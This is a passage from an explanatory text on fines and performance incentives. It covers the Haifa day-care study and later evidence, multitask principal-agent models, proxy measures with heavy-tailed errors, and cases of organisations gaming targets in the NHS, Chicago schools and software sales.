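Ten centres is a small sample, but the two groups' results did not overlap. Between the first four weeks and the fine period, weekly lateness rose by at least five pick-ups in every fined centre and did not rise by as much as one in any control centre. If the fine had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 210 chance of the six largest increases all occurring in the six fined centres. However, the trial began with twelve centres, and Gneezy and Rustichini dropped two because their records were incomplete.

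The four-week baseline is also short, given how much the counts varied. One centre went from 3 late pick-ups one week to 14 the next. The six fined centres started slightly below the controls, so some of their increase might have been a return to normal after an unusually good first month. But that would not explain why they rose to twice the controls' level and stayed there for three months.

The accuracy of the records is a more serious concern. The Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found it hard to believe that the experiment could have gone as described in a country where, he wrote, people rarely enforce rules. After asking how the researchers collected the data, he concluded that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records. He also said he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. The economics website Econlib quoted his criticism in 2005.

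Staff might also have recorded lateness more carefully once it brought in money, though the timing is somewhat against this. Better record-keeping should have raised recorded lateness as soon as the fine began, but it fell in the first week and then rose for three weeks. It also stayed high after the fine ended, when lateness no longer brought in money. No pattern in the figures can rule out invented or careless records, however.

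Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the trial and described it in a short unpublished report, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). They again used ten centres, with four as controls and a NIS 10 fine, this time over 18 weeks. Following Rubinstein's suggestions, they got the managers to agree that he could call and ask about the study. One of the two economists also interviewed some parents, who confirmed that the centres had collected the fine. Lateness rose in the six fined centres and stayed level in the controls. After the fine ended, lateness in the fined centres rose further, as the information explanation predicts, and this time the increase was statistically significant.

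The second trial makes a fluke less likely, but it comes from the same two researchers. They promised a more detailed analysis and conceded that their standard significance tests were not entirely correct for such data.

They also tracked individual families for the first time. In the fined centres, families who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness most. Crowding seems to predict the opposite, because parents who had been punctual out of consideration for the teacher had the most of that motive to lose. Frequent latecomers had the most reason to worry that the centre might act against them, so they would have been the most relieved to learn that it would only charge NIS 10. But they may have had jobs that finished late, which would have given them more opportunities to use the extra time under either explanation.

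### Asking people what they would do

For *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked how late they would expect to be. They randomly assigned respondents to one of two fines or to an appeal to social norms. A second survey did the same for reporting income to the tax authorities.

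In both surveys the fines reduced the behaviour, and respondents expected other people to react as they did. When the fine ended, respondents went back to their original answers. Metcalf and colleagues also asked about people's reasons and found very little sign that fines displaced social motives. Respondents' worries about unspecified consequences did not change in the way they would if the information explanation were correct.

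This is evidence against the idea that merely mentioning a fine makes most people see an obligation as a purchase. It is weaker evidence about what parents do. Someone reading a vignette has just read about the fine and loses nothing by promising to be punctual, whereas a parent deciding whether to leave work at half past three may not be thinking about the fine. Respondents also have no history with the teacher or the owner. If the fine works by changing what parents believe about an owner they have dealt with for months, a few lines of description may not reproduce their original belief. People who do small tasks for small payments may also be unusually sensitive to small charges.

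Time may matter even more. In Haifa, lateness fell in the first week of the fine, so anyone judging it then would have agreed with the survey respondents. The backfire did not appear until the second week, and Gneezy and Rustichini think parents were gradually testing how the centres would react. A survey cannot easily reproduce several weeks of being late and finding that nothing happens.

### Experiments with real money

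Laboratory experiments can separate the explanations better, because the experimenter controls what people know and who receives the payment. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), participants received money for accepting a contract to do a task. If they broke the contract, they kept the money but left a partner with extra work. The contract either specified no payment for breaking it, or required a payment to the partner that was low compared with the extra work or in proportion to it.

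On average, people performed equally well under all three contracts because two opposite reactions cancelled out. A payment made mainly self-interested people more likely to do the work, as the ordinary theory of deterrence predicts, but made people who cared more about others less likely to do it. The same payment should therefore lower performance in a group with enough people who care about others.

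In a fourth version, the payment went to the experimenter, so it could no longer compensate the partner. The considerate participants then complied more rather than less. Kornhauser and colleagues take this as causal evidence that people had treated the payment to the partner as the price of permission to breach the contract. Because the contract stated the cost of a breach, a hidden threat is unlikely to explain the difference.

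The Haifa fine falls between these two versions. Parents paid the owner, with whom they had a contract, but the payment did not benefit the teacher who had to stay. If parents had thought about where the money went, they might have felt less entitled to the extra time than they apparently did.

*Fee vs Fine* reports another laboratory experiment, in which participants could take money but faced a penalty for it. The penalty was the same size whether they paid it beforehand, like a fee, or afterwards, like a fine. The fee significantly reduced the total amount taken, while the fine had no significant overall effect. Under both, some people took more than they would have with no penalty and others stopped taking altogether, but more people stopped under the fee. These results complicate the idea that a penalty backfires because it is called a price. If a price simply gave people permission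 to take money, the fee should have been less effective than the fine.

### Small fines outside the laboratory

A Norwegian case resembles the one in Haifa. Patients who no longer need hospital treatment but have no place in long-term care stay on and occupy beds, a problem known as bed-blocking. One large Norwegian hospital fined the owners of care institutions for such delays, while another did not. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* reports that bed-blocking fell after a change in the two hospitals' catchment areas moved some care providers from the hospital with fines to the one without.

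In Haifa, lateness did not fall when the fine ended. The care providers, however, had moved to a different hospital, where they had not seen how managers responded to delays. Either the removal of the price or the renewed uncertainty could therefore explain the improvement. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

Several health services have tried fining patients who miss appointments. Blæhr, Væggemose and Søgaard (2018), in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of fining non-attendance at public hospitals*, randomly assigned appointments at a Danish outpatient clinic to a fine or no fine. Only about 5% of patients missed their appointments without a fine, and they found that the fine did not reduce this. They also do not conclude that it made attendance worse, even though the fine was small and nearly everyone already attended.

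A Virginia clinic for high-risk pregnancies had a similar experience on a larger scale after it introduced a financial penalty for missed appointments in May 2020. *Impact of Patient-Directed Financial Penalties on Appointment Non-Adherence Rates* (Forbes, Karpov and colleagues, 2025) covers 272,335 appointments over the two years before the change and the two years after. The share of missed appointments averaged 11.1% before and 10.6% after. Because the penalty started in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, even this small difference is hard to attribute to the penalty.

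Some fines have been followed by large improvements. *To charge or not to charge* (Leibner, Brammli-Greenberg and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on missed appointments, describes a $30 fine after which the no-show rate among patients who had repeatedly missed appointments fell from 20.1% to 9.27%. Some of that fall may have happened without the fine, because people singled out after a bad run tend to do better afterwards. The review describes the overall results of the research as mixed and stresses that the size of the fine matters.

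They also describe a community health centre that, instead of fining patients who consistently missed appointments, barred them until they had completed a formal reinstatement process. Missed appointments fell from 34% to 11% within two years, though running the system took 20 hours of staff time a week. Part of the improvement must have come from excluding the worst offenders. Still, the centre imposed the kind of exclusion the Haifa parents may have feared, and it spelled out that consequence in advance.

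The review is mainly about a proposed Israeli law that would let health plans charge patients when they book and keep the money if they miss the appointment. Leibner and colleagues expect the law to have little effect on attendance. In their model, a patient who has already paid doesn't get the money back whether or not they attend, so the payment gives them no extra reason to come. It may encourage them to cancel in time, since they would then get a refund.

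Fines also worked where customers already knew the rules. Haselhuhn, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior*, studied late fees for rented videos. Customers who had paid a fee were more likely to return their next videos on time, even after allowing for anything new they had learned about the rules. Large fees had more effect than small ones, and the effect of both faded quickly. A video shop is already a business, so a late fee has little goodwill to destroy. Its customers also had no reason to fear anything much worse than a fee.

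Apesteguia, Funk and Iriberri (2011) randomly assigned borrowers at Barcelona's public libraries to receive different e-mails (*Promoting Rule Compliance in Daily-Life*). A simple request led people to return items earlier, and a reminder that named the penalties for lateness worked better than a general one. Libraries depend on borrowers' consideration for other readers, much as the day-care centres depended on parents' consideration for teachers. Unlike the day-care fine, however, these penalties were already part of the rules, and the e-mail did not tell borrowers that the library was more lenient than they had thought.

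### When is a fine likely to backfire?

In the terms used earlier, a fine backfires when f is smaller than the combined fall in e and m. A large enough fine will therefore deter people even if it removes all their fear of other consequences and all their consideration for the people affected. Gneezy and Rustichini accept this and mention that many American day-care centres charge late fees that are larger than the fine in their study and grow with the length of the delay. They add, only as a casual observation, that few parents at those centres seem to be late.

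A small fine is most likely to increase the behaviour it punishes when it weakens people's existing reasons for behaving well. One such reason is uncertainty about what would happen if they didn't. The notice at the Haifa day-care centres listed the amount of the fine, when it applied and how to pay it, but did not mention what would happen to parents who were late every week. If a centre also gave a credible warning that persistent lateness could lose a child their place, parents would still expect that something worse than the fine might happen. American centres typically announce their late fees at the start of the year, so parents there have no earlier, vaguer threat for the fee to replace.

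A fine can also backfire by displacing a working norm of consideration for others. It may displace a lot of consideration where people hold back out of regard for a particular person, but none where they already treat the matter as a commercial transaction. The laboratory results suggest that the risk is greater when the money goes to the injured party as compensation. The Danish trial shows that a fine doesn't necessarily backfire where people already behave well. Perhaps patients attend hospital appointments mostly because they want the treatment, and a fine doesn't change that.

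The evidence for these conditions comes more from laboratory experiments and comparisons between very different settings than from direct field tests. Day-care centres could test the role of information at little expense. A randomly chosen group of centres would announce that nothing happens to parents who come late, without introducing a fine. If lateness doubled there too, parents in Haifa were probably responding to what they learned about the owner from the fine; if it did not, the price itself would be the more likely cause.

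## Why does rewarding an imperfect measure distort effort?

The day-care fine applied to a single act, but most agents have several tasks, and their principal can usually measure only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom built the standard economic model of this situation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They start from the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Earlier models gave the agent only one task, so they could reproduce only the supporters' argument.

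### Two tasks and one supply of effort

Suppose a teacher puts effort e1 into basic skills and e2 into higher-level thinking, and the school can measure only the first. Effort is tiring, and the more the teacher puts into one task, the more tiring each further unit of effort on the other becomes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without extra pay, because many enjoy their job up to a point.

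Let the teacher's cost of effort be

½(e1² + e2²) + ½·e1·e2

where the last term makes the tasks compete. Each unit of effort on either task gives the teacher satisfaction worth 1, and the school adds a bonus of β for each unit of effort on basic skills. The teacher does more of each task until another unit costs as much as it brings in. Another unit of basic skills costs e1 + ½e2 and brings in 1 + β. Another unit of higher-level thinking costs e2 + ½e1 and brings in 1. Solving the two equations gives

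e1 = 2/3 + (4/3)β and e2 = 2/3 − (2/3)β

| Bonus β | Effort on basic skills | Effort on higher-level thinking | Product of the two | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus of 1 doesn't change how much the teacher enjoys teaching higher-level thinking. But when the teacher is already putting 2 units of effort into basic skills, even the first bit of effort on higher-level thinking would add as much strain as satisfaction, so the teacher puts none into it. Total effort has risen from 1.33 to 2, and effort on the measured task has tripled. A head teacher who looked only at test scores, or at how tired the staff were, would think the scheme had worked.

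The effect on the students depends on how the two kinds of teaching combine. If an education is only as good as its weaker half, as in the last column, any bonus makes it worse. If its value is the product of the two efforts, a small bonus helps a little, a bonus of 0.5 has no net effect, and a bonus of 1 makes the education worthless. So the fact that students need both kinds of teaching doesn't by itself mean the bonus should be zero.

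Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus when only one task can be measured. With the costs used here, it becomes

β = (B1 − ½B2) / (1 + ¾rσ²)

where B1 and B2 are what the school gains from one more unit of effort on each task, r is how strongly the teacher dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the luck in test scores. The ½ appears because each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit on higher-level thinking, so the numerator is what the school gains after subtracting what it loses. If luck plays no part and the value of an education is the product of the two efforts, the best bonus is 1/7, or about 0.14. That is lower than the 0.25 that would be best for the students, since the formula also counts the cost to the teacher of the extra work.

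If another unit of higher-level thinking is worth more than twice as much as another unit of basic skills, the formula gives a negative bonus, so teachers' pay falls when scores rise. Teachers could then let scores fall without losing anything. The school therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

This assumes that the tasks compete. If they help each other, so that the last term of the cost is −½·e1·e2, the teacher puts 2 units of effort into each task without a bonus. A bonus of 1 then raises effort on basic skills to 3.33 and on higher-level thinking to 2.67. Opponents of test-based pay are therefore claiming that time and energy spent on one kind of lesson leave less for the other.

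Holmstrom and Milgrom get their starkest result from the opposite extreme, where the agent cares only about total hours, not how they are divided. In their example, the owner of a house being renovated can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care at all is worthless. For a flat fee, the builder will work a certain number of hours and is happy to divide them as the owner likes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than one spent on detail, so all the hours go into speed. Penalising punctuality is no better, because the builder then ignores the schedule and works fewer hours. The owner should therefore pay a flat fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

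They use this result to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely reward timely completion, while contracts for commercial buildings, where the buyer can specify and check quality, often do. They acknowledge another plausible explanation: homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would cancel any deadline. The flat-fee result is also fragile because it depends on a builder who will abandon one task entirely for a slight advantage in the other, whereas the teacher in the table shifts effort gradually.

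Pay in these examples rises in proportion to the measure. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, separates distortions caused by the measure from those caused by the shape of the pay plan. An agent who is paid a lump sum for reaching an annual quota and reaches it in October has no further reason to work until January, even if the measure captures everything the principal wants. Gibbons cites evidence of such effects from sales quotas and from executive bonus plans with floors and ceilings.

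### What makes a measure good?

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that basing pay on something other than the principal's objective does not generally produce the best possible effort, even from an agent who is indifferent to risk. How much is lost depends on how similarly the measure and the objective respond to the agent's actions.

Gibbons explains this with two actions that, unlike the teacher's tasks, don't compete. One unit of each action raises the goal by f1 and f2, and raises the measure by g1 and g2. If we draw each pair of numbers as an arrow, with θ as the angle between the arrows, the best bonus is

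β = (f1g1 + f2g2) / (g1² + g2²) = (length of f / length of g) × cos θ

The first factor adjusts for scale, since a measure that is easy to move should carry a small bonus per unit. The second factor measures alignment. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case paying for the measure achieves nothing.

Suppose a sales manager can find new customers, which is worth 1 to the firm per unit of effort, or persuade existing customers to take next quarter's deliveries early, which is worth nothing. Either action raises recorded sales by 1 per unit of effort, so the arrows for value to the firm and recorded sales are 45 degrees apart. Each action costs the manager half the square of the effort put into it. The best bonus is ½ per unit of recorded sales, at which the manager puts half a unit of effort into each action, and the firm and the manager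 together gain ¼. They would gain ½ if the firm could pay for new customers alone. At a bonus of 1 the manager would find twice as many customers, but the total cost of effort would cancel out the whole gain. Even under the best available contract, half of the manager's effort goes into gaming, and the firm accepts this because a smaller bonus would lose it too many new customers.

How closely a measure has followed the goal in the past is a poor guide to how well it will work as an incentive, though principals often rely on it. Gibbons credits this point to Baker. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones, so a manager paid on earnings will neglect the long run. If every manager had always worked in exactly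 the same way, all the variation in both figures would come from the economy. The correlation could then be perfect, but it would be no help in predicting what managers would do once their pay depended on earnings.

A low correlation between a measure and the goal can also be misleading. The measure may respond to the agent's actions exactly as the goal does, yet be so affected by luck that the two seem barely related. Such a measure encourages the right actions but makes the agent's pay risky, and a cautious agent will want compensation for that risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, therefore describes a measure by two separate quantities, distortion and risk. Reducing one often increases the other. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007) points out that evaluating a chief executive on accounting figures instead of the share price removes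 some luck from the executive's pay, but often leads the executive to focus too much on the short term.

When agents compete, measures can distort behaviour even if nobody sets out to game them. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) simulates a profession whose members are ranked by an imperfect measure, as scientists are by publications. Low scorers risk having to leave, and their replacements copy the winners' practices with small random changes, so practices drift towards whatever raises the measure. The drift tends to stop at a fairly stable level that depends on the cosine of the angle between measure and goal, and on how much people care about doing the job well for its own sake. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, working only towards the measure harms the goal. The simulation shows that selection alone could produce this drift, but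 the paper doesn't measure the angle for any real profession, so we can't use it to estimate how far science or any other field has drifted.

### When does more pressure do harm?

The angle between measure and goal describes the effect of ordinary actions. Under strong pressure, only extreme scores count, so errors in the measure matter more. A small example shows why the frequency of very large errors matters so much in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model.

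Suppose that half the applicants for a job are good (G = 1) and half are poor (G = 0), and that each applicant's test score is G plus an error unrelated to G. The employer takes everyone whose score reaches a pass mark. A good applicant needs an error of 9 to reach a mark of 10, and a poor one needs an error of 10. The share of good applicants among those who pass depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9:

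| Pass mark | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normally distributed errors (standard deviation 1), an error of at least 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one of at least 10, so almost everyone who passes is good. With exponential errors averaging 1, each extra unit of error always cuts the probability by a factor of about 2.7, so raising the mark doesn't change the good applicants' advantage. In the power-law column, every error is at least 1 and the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³. An error of at least 9 is then only 1.4 times as likely as one of at least 10, and at a mark of 100 the good applicants' advantage has almost disappeared.

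El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same contrast for any goal spread evenly between a lower and an upper limit. With exponential errors, the goal eventually stops improving, and tighter selection neither helps nor harms it. With power-law errors, the goal improves at first, then falls back as selection tightens.

When errors follow a power law, a higher score among those who pass can indicate a worse applicant. Poor applicants need a larger error to pass, and the larger the error needed, the further applicants tend to overshoot. With a pass mark of 10, the poor applicants who pass score 15 on average and the good ones 14.5, so an employer who picked the highest scorers among them would favour the poor applicants.

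The goal's own distribution also matters. If very high values of the goal are more common than very large errors, the highest scorers are the best, and the correlation at the top approaches 1. If errors have the heavier tail, the relation eventually reverses, but this may require extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, where both the goal and the errors followed power laws, the reversal appeared only when selecting about the top one in four million. A goal with an upper limit can show the reversal with much less selection, which is why their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is so strict.

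In these bounded cases, too much selection only loses the gains, as long as the errors are unrelated to the goal. Even at a mark of 100, the employer does slightly better than by choosing at random. Selection can do worse than chance only if the errors are larger where the goal is lower. If the poor applicants' power-law errors were twice as large, only 11% of those who reached 100 would be good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors depend on the goal in this way, the expected goal can fall without limit, even if the errors average zero and vary equally at every level of the goal.

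The multitask model gives a reason to expect such dependence when people respond to an incentive. Suppose some teachers care much more about the bonus than others. Those who care most will tend to have the highest test scores and to have given up the most higher-level teaching. Their scores overstate their students' learning more than other teachers' scores do, and a school that promotes the top scorers will choose them.

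El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a test that underestimated this shift. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true performance, but the version with the best test score achieved 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical study of how often measures in actual use have heavy tails, which one would need to know to apply any of these results.

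### How strong should incentives be?

The multitask model implies that the harder it is to measure the rest of an agent's work, the less a principal should pay for the part that is easy to measure, and sometimes the principal should pay nothing extra for it. In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) states the prediction that complex jobs will typically not have explicit performance pay.

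An employer who pays a flat wage can still influence how workers divide their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making competing activities less attractive. They use this to explain rules against private business during office hours, which they expect to be strictest where performance is hardest to measure. They also show that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest.

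As evidence, they cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on firms that sell electronic components. Many of these firms used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of in-house staff was how hard managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales. This fits the model, in which employees should have weaker incentives than independent agents and therefore suit work that is hard to measure. A rival theory explains the choice by the costs of dealing with outsiders, but most of the variables based on that theory were not significant.

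Fast-food franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it. A salaried manager doesn't own that value, so strong rewards for this month's sales might lead the manager to let the restaurant deteriorate.

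Both patterns were already known when the model appeared, and they concern how firms organise and pay people rather than what those people do. They show that firms behave as if the theory were right, but not that a salaried restaurant manager would neglect the building if offered a commission. Prendergast reports more direct evidence that agents shift their effort towards the tasks that pay, and hospital and school records show the same tendency.

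Weak incentives also have a drawback, because people may do less of the work that the measure captures well. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a car windscreen installation firm that switched from salaries to paying for each piece of work. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new system attracted and kept workers who did well under it. But Gibbons remarks that few jobs are so narrowly defined and so easy to monitor. Bad teaching, for example, is much harder to notice than a badly fitted windscreen.

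A principal may also have no better option than a flawed measure. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* describes a headquarters that knows too little about its projects in Armenia to tell which will be profitable. The headquarters leaves most decisions to the local manager and pays by output, since it has no other good way to align their interests. On this account, strong incentives should be more common in uncertain settings, whereas the older theory predicts weaker incentives there because strong ones make the agent's pay depend more on luck.

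*Misaligned Agents* (2026) suggests that a firm keep strong incentives but hire managers who care especially about the things it measures badly, so that their own preferences offset the effect of the bonus. In the teacher example, suppose that each unit of effort on higher-level thinking gives the teacher satisfaction worth 2 instead of 1. Without a bonus, this teacher would neglect basic skills completely. A bonus of 1 led the first teacher to abandon higher-level thinking, but it leads this one to put 1.33 units of effort into each task, twice what the first teacher managed on a flat wage. However, the school would have to identify such teachers before hiring them, and once applicants knew what it was looking for, they would all have a reason to claim they fit.

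## How do organisations and regulated parties game targets and sanctions?

In the multitask model, agents respond to a flawed measure by moving effort towards what it measures. Organisations can often respond more easily by doing just enough to cross a threshold, changing the record, or moving an event to the date that benefits them most. People who face a ban or penalty can also rearrange their property or paperwork so that the rule no longer applies to them.

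### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each National Health Service organisation in England an annual star rating, a single published score based on about 50 targets. Managers of badly rated organisations risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning, where managers gamed targets in two ways. If planners base next year's target on this year's output, a manager who beats the target easily will get a harder one, so a prudent manager beats it by 5% but never by 25%. If planners instead set everyone the same target, managers who would otherwise have done better can relax until they only just meet it.

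Since 1996 the government had wanted every English ambulance service to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, then found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses falls gradually, though somewhat unevenly, from one minute to the next. Some records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had lowered times that were between eight and nine minutes. Drivers hurrying to meet the limit might produce a small bump, but they would be unlikely to produce a sharp spike.

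Rewriting those times is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because lifting a service from 40% to 70% this way would require 30% of its calls to fall between eight and nine minutes. But services also started the clock at different points, and a later start shortens every recorded response time. They differed over which calls counted, too, and the share they logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Slow responses probably became less common, though by less than the figures suggested.

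Some patients may have waited longer than before. Critics alleged that ambulance services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where a crew can reach more people in eight minutes. In some places, patients in urgent need got lower priority than less serious cases whose grade counted towards the target.

Hospital emergency departments had a similar but much weaker peak at their four-hour limit. Some kept ambulances queueing outside, which may have delayed help for seriously ill people because those ambulances could not answer other calls. The clearest harm came from an eye clinic. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that a major hospital had met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, probably an undercount.

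Bevan and Hood cite investigations in which between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Small schemes with eligibility rules can also be gamed. Gubler, Larkin and Pierce's *Motivational spillovers from awards* studied an attendance award at one of five industrial laundry plants. The award improved the attendance of workers who had often been late, but the improvement did not become a habit, and workers gamed the award criteria.

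### Changed answers in Chicago

Teachers can meet a target for test scores by correcting their pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of Chicago's public elementary classrooms each year. Jacob and Levitt had every answer that children in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's standardised tests from 1993 to 2000, but they couldn't look for erasures because they didn't have the answer sheets.

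They looked for two signs of cheating. One is a jump in a class's scores that disappears the next year, since children tend to keep what a good teacher has taught them but not marks that somebody added. They ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against others in the same grade, subject and year, and computed

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year, and whose pupils rank at 0.10 the next, scores 1.71 out of a possible 2. If the pupils rank at 0.50 instead, the score is 1.15.

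The other sign of cheating is an unusual pattern of answers. The quickest way for a teacher to cheat is to fill in the same run of answers for many children, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to arise by chance. They also checked whether the children's answers were unusually similar overall, whether the similarities were concentrated in certain questions, and whether the class got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

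Suspicious answers and a jump in scores that later disappears can each occur without cheating. In most classes the two are only weakly related, but among classes with the most suspicious answers, the chance of such a jump rises steeply. Jacob and Levitt estimated cheating by measuring how far this chance exceeded what the usual relation would predict. Their estimates ranged from 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year, depending on the cutoff they used.

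The method found no cheating in imaginary classes made by shuffling children, but it misses many real cases. In simulations where a teacher changed six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60% of the cheats. It wrongly flagged a good teacher with the same gains only 2% of the time.

In spring 2002 the school system let them test their predictions. It re-examined more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives average gains since spring 2001, in the test's standard units:

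| Classes | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | no retest | 16.9 | no retest |

Randomly chosen classes also kept most of their gains, which fell from 14.5 to 12.2. Classes with suspicious answers and large gains had learned about as much as the rest of the city, but their official gains were nearly twice as large. Classes with suspicious answers but no large gains had learned only about half as much as usual, which the cheating had hidden. The retest shows that recorded results improved where learning had not, but it doesn't show that cheating made anyone learn less. The school system used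 the results to start disciplinary action against some teachers, principals and other staff.

Cheating also increased when more depended on the scores. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. If a school on probation did not improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. The city also began to hold back children in certain grades who scored too low. In classes one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, which are large increases relative to the overall rate of 1.1%.

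Classes one standard deviation above average had little to fear from either policy and showed no significant change. The difference between weak and strong classes remains when Jacob and Levitt compare classes in the same school and year, so it does not simply reflect bad schools getting worse. The threat was also fairly remote, because the city did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years.

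Teachers also cheated less when cheating was harder. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, while those with mixed-grade classes, who had to handle two tests with different answers, were 65% less likely. Jacob and Levitt cite other research that found schools trying to feed children more calories on test days and suspending disruptive pupils during the tests.

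### Software deals and the end of the quarter

A salesperson can game a quarterly target by choosing when a deal closes, without falsifying anything. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) explains that firms selling large software systems to businesses usually pay a commission rate that rises with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter or year.

A firm might pay salespeople 2% on their first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 5% on anything above that. A salesperson with two $1 million deals earns $40,000 by closing them in different quarters and $70,000 by closing them in the same one. If the second customer would rather wait, the salesperson can offer 10% off for signing now and still earn $65,000. The firm would have made the sale anyway, so it loses $100,000 in revenue and pays $25,000 more in commission.

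In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) measured how salespeople's incentives affected pricing at a leading software vendor. According to Kwak, the data cover close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, averaging about $350,000 each. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more, which cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue.

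A reader of Kwak's article with 25 years in the industry blamed quarter-end discounts on executives who approve them to improve quarterly figures. He added that customers have learned to wait for the discounts. Both explanations are plausible, but they apply to everyone's deals at the end of a quarter, whereas the gain from timing a deal well depends on how much each salesperson has already sold. Larkin's calculation uses that difference, so the commission plan probably explains much of the discounting.

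Managers may also have a personal interest in allowing gaming. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers with their own quotas at 244 firms. Managers close to their quota had a reason to keep weak salespeople and lower their quotas. He estimates that this explains 13–15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

Larkin's 6–8% loss does not include any benefit from the commission plan. Kwak points out that the plan may make salespeople work hard enough to cover the loss. *Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021) finds such a benefit in small retail teams, which sold more on days when a bonus or a higher commission rate was within reach. Sales also clustered at the points where the rate went up, even though the next sale would have earned the team more, so the teams seem to have treated those points as goals.

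Harikesh Nair and Sanjog Misra found the opposite at a large contact-lens manufacturer (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2011). They modelled every sales agent and found that the firm would make more profit without quotas. Agents with no hope of reaching the quota had a reason to put off effort until the next cycle. Perhaps the results differ because agents who deal with the same clients all year can move a purchase to another month more easily than shop staff can.

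### Mexico City's day without a car

In November 1989 Mexico City banned each car from the roads one weekday a week, depending on the last digit of its licence plate. Cars with plates ending in 0 or 1 could not drive on Monday, those ending in 2 or 3 on Tuesday, and so on. If drivers had obeyed and changed nothing else, weekday driving by these cars would have fallen by a fifth.

Eskeland and Feyzioglu (1997) concluded that the ban, called Hoy No Circula, had been counterproductive and that driving had increased. They suspected that people's greater use of old cars and extra weekend driving had contributed. In *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, Davis (2008) used frequent readings from air-monitoring stations and found no evidence that levels of any pollutant he examined had fallen. He also found signs that more vehicles were in circulation and that more of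 them were heavy polluters. According to Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*, the additional cars were mostly used ones, and people also took more taxis.

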